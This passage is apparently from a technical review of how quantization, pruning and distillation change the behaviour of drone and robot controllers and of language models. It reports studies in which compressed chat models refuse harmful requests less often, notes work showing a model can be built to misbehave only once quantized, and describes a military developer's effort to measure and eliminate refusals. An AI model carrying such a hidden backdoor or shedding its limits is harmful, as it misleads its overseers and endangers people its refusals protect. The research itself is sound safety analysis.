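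Bukhari and colleagues left the action heads of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT at 16 bits, which probably explains why their copies of OpenVLA-OFT never collapsed the way Xu and colleagues' did. They also found that the same 16-bit file of π0.5 scored 3.7 points lower on LIBERO-plus when they ran it with different software, a drop unrelated to rounding.

*Quantizing in the Loop* (Chen, Chamadol and colleagues, 2026) explains how feedback can amplify rounding errors. Suppose part of a network calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is almost zero in all the sample data. A method that minimizes error on those samples can round w₂ very coarsely, because doing so barely changes the measured error. The compressed model then moves the robot slightly differently, into a situation where x₂ is not zero. The rounding error in w₂ now affects the output and pushes the robot further off course.

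To address this, they run a first compressed copy through 256 simulated episodes, add the situations it reaches to the sample data, and round the original again. They then retrain a small part of the result. At 2 bits, GPTQ lowered π0.5's success on changed scenes from 76.5 to 39.3 percent. The best existing method reached 72.6 percent, and theirs reached 74.9. On a real robot arm, their 2-bit copy succeeded in 58 of 75 trials and the original in 59. At 1 bit, their method completed 80 percent of ordinary LIBERO tasks but only about 50 percent on the changed scenes.

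*ActQuant* (2026) measures drift directly by letting a compressed copy control the simulated arm and calculating what the FP16 original would have done in every situation the copy reached. It compares two copies at 2.5 bits per weight, one of which succeeded in 38 of 50 runs and the other in 6. The two copies' deviations from the original differed more in the middle of the runs than late in the runs, when the difference was only 12 percent.

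### When compression changes the timing

A faster model can correct its errors sooner. In *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025), an INT8 model for a tiny walking robot could update its commands ten times as often, and the faster feedback limited the effect of the rounding errors.

Delay has the opposite effect. Suppose a controller slightly overcorrects, removing 1.2 times the error it sees at each step. With an up-to-date picture, an error of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and dies away. If the picture is one step old, the rule becomes

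e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2 × e(t−1)

and the error swings back and forth, growing by about 10 percent per step. Compression can add delay, because not every chip calculates faster with fewer bits. On a Jetson AGX Thor, every 4-bit version that Bukhari and colleagues timed was slower than its 16-bit original, by 13 to 93 percent.

Making a control model faster can cause problems if it was trained at a different decision rate. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Ou, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that makes 13.3 decisions per second from its three latest camera frames, taken one decision apart. If it decided twice as often, an obstacle would move half as far between frames and might seem to be approaching more slowly. The team therefore trained the model at the rate the drone's chip could sustain.

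How many movements a robot makes before looking again also matters. Xu and colleagues found that a robot succeeded less often when it made 50 movements before looking again instead of the intended 10. Singh and colleagues' FP32 model took 114 milliseconds per prediction, longer than the 100 milliseconds between movements, but this hardly mattered because it predicted only once every 100 movements. If the model had to predict before every movement, only its FP16 and INT8 versions would be fast enough.

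A benchmark of the model alone also leaves out part of an aircraft's reaction time. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which times a model for drones, notes that the camera, flight controller, motors and airframe all add delay.

### What flight tests show

Ou and colleagues' drone weighs 56 grams and carries a 1.2 MB INT8 network that steers it around obstacles. The drone reached its goal without touching anything in 14 of 17 flights: 5 of 5 on the easiest course, 5 of 6 on the next and 4 of 6 on the hardest. A separate controller stabilizes the aircraft 500 times a second, so the network's errors affect the drone's route and speed more than its balance. The team compared INT8 with FP32 only in simulation. In a visually busy hall, the INT8 version succeeded in 19 of 30 runs and the FP32 version in 21, a difference that could easily be chance.

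They also replayed camera frames from real flights through the compressed network, and its commands correlated with the reference commands at 1.00. This is a useful check, but a constant offset doesn't change a correlation. If every turning command were slightly too far to the left, the correlation would still be 1.00, and the offset would act like d in the formula above.

Other studies of tiny drones measure the effect of rounding by testing networks on stored pictures. *Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs* (2024) reports that INT8 reduced classification accuracy in only one of four networks, by 2 percent, but slightly increased the error of the continuous output in all four. In *A Map-free Deep Learning-based Framework for Gate-to-Gate Monocular Visual Navigation* (2025), the average error in locating the corners of a gate rose from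 1.40 to 1.45 pixels at INT8. These results suggest that d is small, but they can't show how the errors develop in flight.

Larger models can also run on drones. In *OpenFlyV2*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) put a vision-language-action model with 1 billion weights on a DJI drone with a Jetson Orin NX. It reached landmarks by following instructions worded like everyday speech in 48 of 100 flights. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports 91 successes in 101 flights on different tasks. Both figures show what an onboard system can do, but neither isolates the effect of compression. The flights also don't resemble a fast attack on a moving vehicle, which leaves much less time to correct an error.

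Comparing the original and compressed models in flight is difficult because the original may be too large or too slow to run on the drone. The original could run on a ground computer instead, but the radio link would add delay, so the test would measure the effect of that delay along with the effect of lower precision.

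## Does a compressed language model still keep to its limits?

At 8 bits, a compressed language model usually refuses harmful requests about as often as the original. At 4 bits, some copies refuse much less often, some refuse a little more often, and many hardly change. Ordinary quality scores don't distinguish between these groups. All of this evidence comes from chat requests. None of the studies cited here tests whether a compressed model still declines an order outside its authority, stops when someone tells it to abort, or waits for a human to confirm.

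### What the tests measure

Developers teach a chat model its limits late in training, with examples of requests it should decline. These limits are stored in the same weights as everything else the model learns, so rounding the weights can change them. Most studies measure the refusal rate on lists of harmful requests. Many also report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, often when the wording disguises them. Some also test truthfulness with questions about common misconceptions, or bias with questions that invite a stereotyped answer.

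A request in a chat test is harmful whoever makes it, but for a weapon or command system, whether an order is allowed can depend on which commander gives it and the area where it applies.

| Behavior | What a test could count | Nearest measure in the studies below |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a task outside its authority | Unauthorized orders declined, and authorized ones accepted | Refusal of harmful and of harmless requests |
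| Stopping on an abort | Runs with no further action after the abort | None |
| Asking for confirmation | Runs in which the model waits before an irreversible step | None |

If ordinary software handles the abort, for example by cutting power to the motors, compressing the model can't affect it. Compression matters when a language model gives the orders, as in Scout AI's demonstration, where a large model planned the attack and smaller ones ran on the vehicles. A plainly worded abort probably leaves a wide gap between the model's scores for stopping and for carrying on, so rounding would rarely flip the decision, but a vague message such as "hold off on the second one" may leave a narrow gap.

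Kaya reports that a copy of the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, sometimes failed to end its reply and went on to write the user's next message. This happened in 10.5 percent of replies to 200 harmless prompts, but never with the original or with four other compressed copies. It also happened when Kaya ran the rounded weights at 16 bits, so the weights caused the fault, not the program running them. In a system that waits for an operator's approval, such a model could write the approval itself, and the surrounding software would have to distinguish the model's text from the operator's.

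### Copies that kept their quality but refused less

Kadadekar tested whether a developer can check a compressed model's quality and skip the safety tests. The study used six models with up to about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. Forty of these are GGUF files at seven levels of precision, and the other eleven are 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. Each combination received about 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The main quality score measures how close the model's text is in meaning to a reference text.

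Kadadekar called a copy a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition:

| Model | Format | Quality (points) | Refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
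| Mistral, 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth copy, Mistral in the Q2_K format, lost 11.4 points on refusal and missed the definition only because it also lost 2.1 points on quality. A quality test would have caught two others, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, because their quality fell along with their refusals.

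A more refined quality score wouldn't have solved the problem. Kadadekar examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every one, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

The formats differed greatly. In the next table, the digit in a GGUF name is roughly the number of bits, and the last column uses labels from a language model used as a judge.

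| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers | Rejected after safety checks | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

Oddly, 4-bit AWQ changed refusal more than three times as much as the coarsest GGUF format. The software may be part of the reason. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in two others. Judging by the row counts, all six baselines were GGUF files, so every AWQ or GPTQ figure compares two programs as well as two precisions. Programs can format the same request differently, which could change refusals on its own. Rounding also can't easily explain an 8-point gain in quality.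 The warning about relying on quality scores still holds, because a developer who switches formats usually switches programs too. But the falls of 12 to 68 points for AWQ and GPTQ don't cleanly measure the effect of rounding. The two GGUF hidden dangers, with falls of 12 and 14 points, don't have this problem.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. The table of nine copies uses a direct refusal score, and the judge's labels give smaller changes in several cases. No Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.2 points under those labels, so the Q3_K_S Llama copy would have fallen below the 10-point cutoff. Kadadekar didn't use human labels but had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of the answers. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9 percent of them overall, with 91 percent agreement on refusals but only 74 percent on truthfulness. Kadadekar reports that all ten copies kept their classification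 after the relabeling.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed copies, using two kinds of test. In the first, Kaya started the model's reply to a harmful request with a few words of agreement and measured how often the model went on to give harmful content. In the second, the model received disguised harmful requests and wrote the whole reply itself.

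In the first test, 4-bit rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of giving harmful content from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. In the second, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. Neither model changed significantly in the other test, and the third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either.

The Llama copy also refused more of the harmless requests that were worded like disguised harmful ones, 15.2 percent instead of 9.5, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. A command system with this fault would refuse proper orders because they sounded suspicious.

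Kaya built copies with altered rounding errors to test whether these shifts came from the particular errors or from any disturbance of that size. In some copies, Kaya shuffled the errors among neighboring weights or replaced them with random noise of equal size. In another, every error had the opposite sign, so a weight originally rounded up by 0.01 was lowered by 0.01 instead. Others had errors half or twice as large. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

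| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, first test | Llama-3.2-3B, second test |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or random errors (average of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Errors halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Errors doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

On average, the shuffled and random errors hardly moved either model, while the real errors had an effect that grew with their size and seemed to change direction with their sign. This suggests that the size of the errors alone doesn't explain the shift. The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen, because individual random copies of Llama moved by as much as 7 points in either direction, and the three shuffled copies averaged −4.8, almost half of the real shift.

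When Llama's errors were halved, its predictions of ordinary text were almost unchanged, but it already complied 5.8 points less often. Engineers often use such predictions to check a compressed model, and they would probably have missed this shift that way.

At 8 bits, the judged label changed on 3 to 10 percent of the prompts in the first test, but changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out, as they often do.

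Kaya's labels are uncertain too. The judge found harmful content in 21.1 percent of Qwen's replies, but Kaya, the only human labeler, found it in 38.3 percent. Many replies opened like a refusal, then began to comply, and broke off at the length limit. Qwen's shift was 19.4 points (95 percent interval 6 to 33) by the human labels, compared with 6.2 by the judge's.

### Why the audits disagree

Both studies tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, but their results conflict. In Kadadekar's tests, the AWQ copy refused 23 percentage points less often than its baseline, and the GPTQ copy 21 points less. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy hardly changed, and the GPTQ copy's rate of complying with disguised requests fell by 5.2 points. The studies used different requests, scoring and compression tools. If the exact pattern of rounding errors matters, as Kaya's controls suggest, two AWQ copies of one model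 can behave differently because their errors differ. Kaya ran the models in two programs but gave them exactly the same input, which rules out differences in formatting. The programs' results didn't differ significantly when they ran the 16-bit originals.

Q4_K_M changed refusal by less than 3 points in every model tested in either study. That is encouraging, but Kadadekar still rejected one of six copies in that format, and none of these models had more than about 7 billion weights.

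Other audits look more reassuring at 4 bits. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) used six judge models to score about 322,000 responses from nine models. With AWQ at 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest defenses and saw its attack success rate rise from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

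They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. A higher temperature changed average attack success only modestly, but it made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable. Temperature and quantization mostly didn't reinforce each other's effects. Testing a drone's model at one temperature and deploying it at another may therefore cause more trouble than quantizing it.

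*Silent Alarm*, by Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), reports a similar result for six models with up to 9 billion weights, tested on 313 forbidden requests. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits with the bitsandbytes software, two models gave the same share of harmful answers as before, and the other four gave a slightly lower share. Qwen3-8B, for instance, went from 6.7 to 5.4 percent.

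*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four quantization methods on Llama and Mistral models, partly with human evaluators. No method was consistently the safest at 4 bits. At 2 bits, the best results came from vector quantization, which rounds small groups of weights together to the nearest entry in a stored list.

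So the large losses Kadadekar found are the exception, and the software may explain part of them. But the other audits don't show that 4-bit copies are safe in general. Prasad and Pal found one model that got much worse, Kharinaev and colleagues found that the safest method varied, and Prosvirnin and colleagues tested only one 4-bit method. An average over many models is also weak evidence of how the copy on a particular drone will behave.

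Most of these tests use a single request in English, but *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. A command system would also have to keep to its limits through a long exchange of orders, reports and changes of plan.

Many programs also quantize the key-value cache, which stores a language model's intermediate results for all the text so far and so grows during long exchanges. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 percent. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by as much as four bits between model families. This is the only evidence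 here on models larger than 9 billion weights, and it concerns quantizing the cache, not the weights. Since the cache format is usually a setting in the software that runs the model, two drones with identical model files could still differ in what they refuse.

### The refusal signal survives

The evidence suggests that a compressed model can refuse less often without losing its ability to recognize harm. Earlier research found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. The further a model's internal state lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Kadadekar compared the direction in the original models and their AWQ and GPTQ copies. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed above 0.97 in every copy, including those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 percentage points.

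Compression can preserve the direction that separates refusal from compliance while shifting the model's internal state along it. Kaya found that the state of the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was further toward compliance than the original's, and that of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B was slightly further toward refusal, which fits their behavior. But several other copies of Qwen moved nearly as far without becoming more compliant. Across 15 versions of Qwen, how far the state moved wasn't significantly correlated with how much behavior changed.

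Kadadekar also looked at the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was equally true in copies that kept refusing. The change was easier to see in the responses. Copies that refused less tended to lose the stock phrases that open a refusal, and their responses were longer and more varied.

Prosvirnin and colleagues measured how well each model detected dangerous requests before it began to answer. They estimated from its internal state which words it was preparing to write, counted those related to risk or refusal, and checked how well the counts separated the forbidden requests from 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Four of the six original models scored about 0.97 or more. Rounding to 8 bits changed the scores by at most about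 0.01. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.895 to about 0.854, yet it gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original.

Either recognition or behavior can therefore change without the other, so measuring a model's internals can't replace testing what it does. The link between them may depend on how the developer trained the model. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, which studies cache quantization, concludes that refusal is concentrated in a few channels in some models and spread over many in others, depending on the late stages of training rather than the network's design. A method based on this finding recovered up to 97 percent of the lost refusals without retraining.

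### Repairing a copy

Engineers can also try to restore refusals by training the compressed model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, first measured the damage from four quantization methods. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the original had an attack success rate of 0.3 percent. The copies, made with harmless sample text where the method needed any, had these rates:

| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Repaired with Q-resafe |
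|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4-bit | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3-bit | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2-bit | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA train the model further during or after rounding, and even slight retraining can weaken a chat model's refusals. With these methods, roughly 90 percent or more of the increase in attack success rate at 4 bits had already appeared at 8 bits, so retraining is probably a larger cause than lost precision. With AWQ, which doesn't retrain the model, the share was about 60 percent. AWQ's attack success rate of 10.5 percent at 8 bits is harder to reconcile with the other studies, in which 8-bit copies hardly changed.

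The paper also reports a much higher attack success rate for 4-bit AWQ, 42.4 percent, but on a harder test that varies how the model chooses its words. The original model scored 25.1 percent on that test at the same setting. Across six settings of the test, 4-bit AWQ raised attack success by 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and by 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma-7B. AWQ therefore does weaken the models' limits, but far less than comparing 42.4 percent with 0.3 percent would suggest.

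The sample text matters even more. When Chen and colleagues included harmful examples in it, the attack success rate against the retrained 4-bit Llama copies rose above 70 percent. The sample text therefore deserves the same scrutiny as training data. Kaya also cites Egashira and colleagues, who showed that someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once quantized.

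The repair uses the original as a teacher. The engineers give the same prompts to both models, mark the original's reply as the better one, and train the copy to prefer it. To protect the copy's other abilities, they estimate which weights matter most for safety and adjust only those. The share they adjust makes a large difference:

| Share of weights adjusted | Attack success | Computing time (GPU hours) |
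|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The repaired copies also scored at least as well as the unrepaired one on a general chat test. But adjusting 60 percent of the weights is a substantial change that produces a new model, so earlier test results for the unrepaired copy no longer apply.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a version without training. They kept the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4, which lowered attack success on one setting of the harder test from 37.1 to 30.6 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for the original model. This takes more memory, an average of 4 + 12f bits per weight if a share f of the weights stays at 16 bits. With their default share of 60 percent, the average would be 11.2 bits, so an 8-billion-weight model would need 11.2 GB instead of 4 GB,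 too much for the Orin Nano's 8 GB.

### Military models on local devices

EdgeRunner AI, an American company, develops language models that soldiers can run on laptops and other local devices without a network. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe a model based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and trained further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They trained it at 16 bits and then rounded it to MXFP4.

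EdgeRunner reports results only from this quantized version, so it tested the number format it intended to field, which is better practice than citing scores from the 16-bit model. On questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, the model matched or beat GPT-5 in most comparisons. These scores measure how much the compressed model knows, not what the rounding changed or whether the model keeps to any limits. One of Kaya's MXFP4 copies wrote the user's messages, and another complied 16 points less often. Those were much smaller models made with different software, so they don't show that EdgeRunner's model has such faults, but they are a good reason to test for them.

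The company later measured refusals in order to eliminate them, the opposite aim from most safety research. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) treat a refusal as a defect because a soldier may need a quick answer about weapons or terrorist tactics. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might wrongly consider unsafe. The team tested 31 public models and three military ones.

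| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, which it is based on | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, modified to refuse less | 69.5% | 29.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, the public model with the most answers | 66.7% | 25.8% |

The military training had barely changed the original model's refusals. The modified version performed about 2 percent worse on other military tasks, and raising the answer rate to 93 percent reduced performance on those tasks by about 14 percent.

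Every question in this set is legitimate, so a compressed copy that had lost all its limits would get a perfect score. A test of authority would also need orders that the model should decline, ideally worded the same as permitted ones but given by the wrong person or for the wrong area. The company argues for removing only the safety behaviors that keep soldiers from their missions and says many others should stay. Its benchmark compares models, not number formats, so it doesn't show whether quantization would change either kind of behavior.

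Quantization might also partly undo a deliberate change to a model's refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Rounding it to 4 bits raised a measure of its internal recognition of danger from 0.59 to 0.68, perhaps because the rounding blurred a precise edit to the weights. Harmful answers fell only slightly, from 90.4 to 87.5 percent. Still, a developer who adjusts a military model's refusals at 16 bits can't assume that the 4-bit version will refuse the same requests.

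## Are pruned and distilled models still the same model?

A pruned model keeps some of the original's weights, but developers usually change them by retraining it. A distilled model is a new network trained to imitate the original. Either can match the original's overall score and still do much worse on rare targets or unusual pictures, or refuse different requests. The original's test results are therefore weaker evidence about these models than about a copy whose weights have only been rounded.

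### How pruning works

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. It can remove most weights with little loss of accuracy, but the tables of weights keep their shape, and an ordinary chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Structured pruning deletes whole channels, so the tables shrink and the network runs faster on any chip. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so deleting half the channels in every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights.

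To decide what to remove, the software gives every weight a score and deletes those with the lowest. The simplest score is the weight's size, |w|. A method called SNIP also uses the gradient, which is how strongly the training error L reacts to a small change in the weight:

score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.005, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.02. SNIP would remove the weight of 0.5, while pruning by size would remove the weight of 0.1. Many networks already multiply each channel by a scaling factor learned in training, and this factor can serve as the channel's score. A channel with a factor near zero hardly affects the next layer.

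Removing weights changes the sums that later layers receive, and the remaining weights were trained to work with the ones removed. Developers therefore usually retrain a pruned network, or prune it in small steps during training. This recovers much of the accuracy, but the pruned network may not give the same answers as the original.

### Losses that the overall score hides

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, showed that an overall score can hide changes in how a model handles particular classes and pictures. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs. The ImageNet test set has 1,000 classes and 50,000 pictures. In the table, a class counts as changed if its accuracy moved significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. A picture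 counts as disputed if the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the original networks.

| Version | Overall accuracy | Changed classes | Disputed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| FP16 | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
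| INT8 weights | 76.1% | 144 | 2,193 |
| INT8 throughout | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

At the 5 percent significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear changed by chance, so the smallest figures mean little. Rounding to FP16 rarely changes an answer, so most of its 2,019 disputed pictures probably come from differences between training runs. But chance can't explain the figures at 70 and 90 percent pruning. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

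The disputed pictures were hard even for the unpruned network, which was only 39.8 percent accurate on those from the 90 percent pruning level. When 85 volunteers examined a sample, they judged that 44 percent of the disputed pictures required a choice between very similar classes, compared with 9 percent of the others. They also found wrong or inadequate labels on 20 percent of the disputed pictures, compared with 9 percent of the others, so some of the apparent damage is disagreement about badly labeled pictures. Still, a drone that has to tell one armored vehicle from another faces many choices between similar classes.

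Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to poor-quality images. At 90 percent pruning, accuracy fell by 4 points on clean images, by 6 points in simulated fog, and by 17 points, from 42 to 25 percent, on images with random black and white specks.

Overall accuracy can miss such losses when they affect a rare class. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show a mobile radar. The original model labels 80 of the radars and 8,910 of the other pictures correctly, so it is 89.9 percent accurate. The pruned copy labels only 50 radars correctly and does equally well on the rest. Its accuracy on radars is 30 percentage points lower, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, to 89.6 percent.

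Mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, shows this loss more clearly because it weights every class equally. With five classes, a 30-point loss in one lowers the average by 6 points. But the score doesn't reveal losses on rare cases within a class, such as trucks under camouflage nets.

Later studies mostly confirm that pruning harms rare classes more. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned networks that recognize diseases in chest X-rays and skin photographs. In the X-ray set, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With all four pruning methods, accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rare diseases. SNIP did the least damage, but the team trained those networks after pruning and didn't retrain the ones pruned by size, so this difference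 may explain part of SNIP's advantage. In *As easy as PIE* (2025), pruned and unpruned language models that sort news articles by topic similarly disagreed mostly on the less common topics.

It is less clear how much of the damage is inherent to pruning. In small networks that detect computer intrusions, *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) traces most of it to a pruning recipe that engineers can change. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that retraining a vision network without pruning shifted the accuracy of individual classes by 5.3 points (standard deviation), and that pruning 70 percent of the weights added shifts of 5.7 points. Developers should therefore recheck the rare classes after retraining a model, even if it hasn't been pruned.

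### Pruned detectors and language models

Sabaghian, Keyvanrad and Moghadami (2025), in *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8*, pruned a medium-sized detector for VisDrone, a dataset of drone images. They removed the half of each layer's channels with the smallest scaling factors, retrained the network, and then distilled the original model into it. The table gives average precision in points, and the overall figure uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

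| Version | Weights | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.9 million | 50.2 | 41.3 | 66.2 | 63.0 |
| Pruned and retrained | 6.8 million | 47.3 | 37.8 | 62.1 | 69.7 |
| Then distilled | 6.8 million | 47.9 | 38.1 | 63.5 | 64.7 |

Pruning lowered the detector's overall score by 2.9 points, but the effect varied with object size. The pruned detector lost 3 to 4 points on small and medium objects and gained almost 7 on large ones. Sabaghian and colleagues suggest that pruning shifted capacity toward dominant features. The gain may also be partly chance, because only about 5 percent of the objects are large. Compiling the pruned detector with TensorRT barely changed its overall score but lowered its score on large objects from 69.7 to 65.4.

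Heavy pruning can also change the kind of mistake a detector makes. In *Efficient Object Detection of Marine Debris using Pruned YOLO Model* (2025), a detector scored 97.6 with 20 percent of its channels removed and 8.0 with 90 percent removed. At 70 percent it drew far too many boxes, which on a drone would mean false targets. At 80 and 90 percent it drew fewer, and a drone would miss targets instead.

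Light pruning with retraining can even improve a model's score. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) reports gains of 0.5 to 0.7 points on road scenes after removing 65 to 70 percent of the weights. Such gains may come from the retraining rather than the smaller size. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), compact detectors were on average 4 points more robust to corrupted laser scans than the originals, but full-size detectors did about equally well when they were retrained too.

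In language models, which weights are removed can matter more for refusals than how many. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing as little as 3 percent of the weights compromised safety. In its own tests, three models pruned by 30 percent refused far more harmful requests when the method protected the parts involved in refusal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights that contribute to unsafe answers raised refusals from 55.7 to 93.2 percent. Like bit width, the percentage pruned is therefore an incomplete description of a compressed model.

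### How distillation works

In distillation, the original is the teacher and the smaller network is the student. The method in common use comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. An ordinary label gives the student only the right class, but the teacher's probabilities also indicate which other classes the picture resembles. These are often too close to zero to have much effect, so the developers soften them with a temperature T above 1, as in temperature scaling:

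| Class | Teacher's raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 6 | 88% | 55% |
| Tank | 4 | 12% | 33% |
| Car | 0 | 0.2% | 12% |

At T = 4, the student learns much more about how tank-like this truck is. With pᵢ for the teacher's probabilities and qᵢ for the student's, both at temperature T, training minimizes

loss = α × (−log q_correct) + (1 − α) × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ)

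The first part rewards the student for predicting the correct label, with q_correct calculated at T = 1. The second rewards agreement with the teacher, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Raising the temperature shrinks the second part's gradients by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² compensates. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set, a smaller network trained only on labels made 146, and the same small network made 74 when it also learned from the teacher. The team then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still recognized 87 percent of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for pictures of other digits had indicated how much each one resembled a 3. Its scores for 3 were too low, and after they raised them by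 a fixed amount, it recognized 98.6 percent. A drone's detector might likewise learn to recognize a vehicle missing from the distillation pictures, but score it too low to pass the confidence threshold.

### Why a student isn't a rounded copy

Quantization changes each weight only slightly when it rounds it, so it mostly flips decisions that were already close. A distilled model (the student) has its own weights, often in a different arrangement, so they have no originals to be compared with and there is no rounding error to limit. The student can confidently give a different answer from the teacher even where the teacher was also confident.

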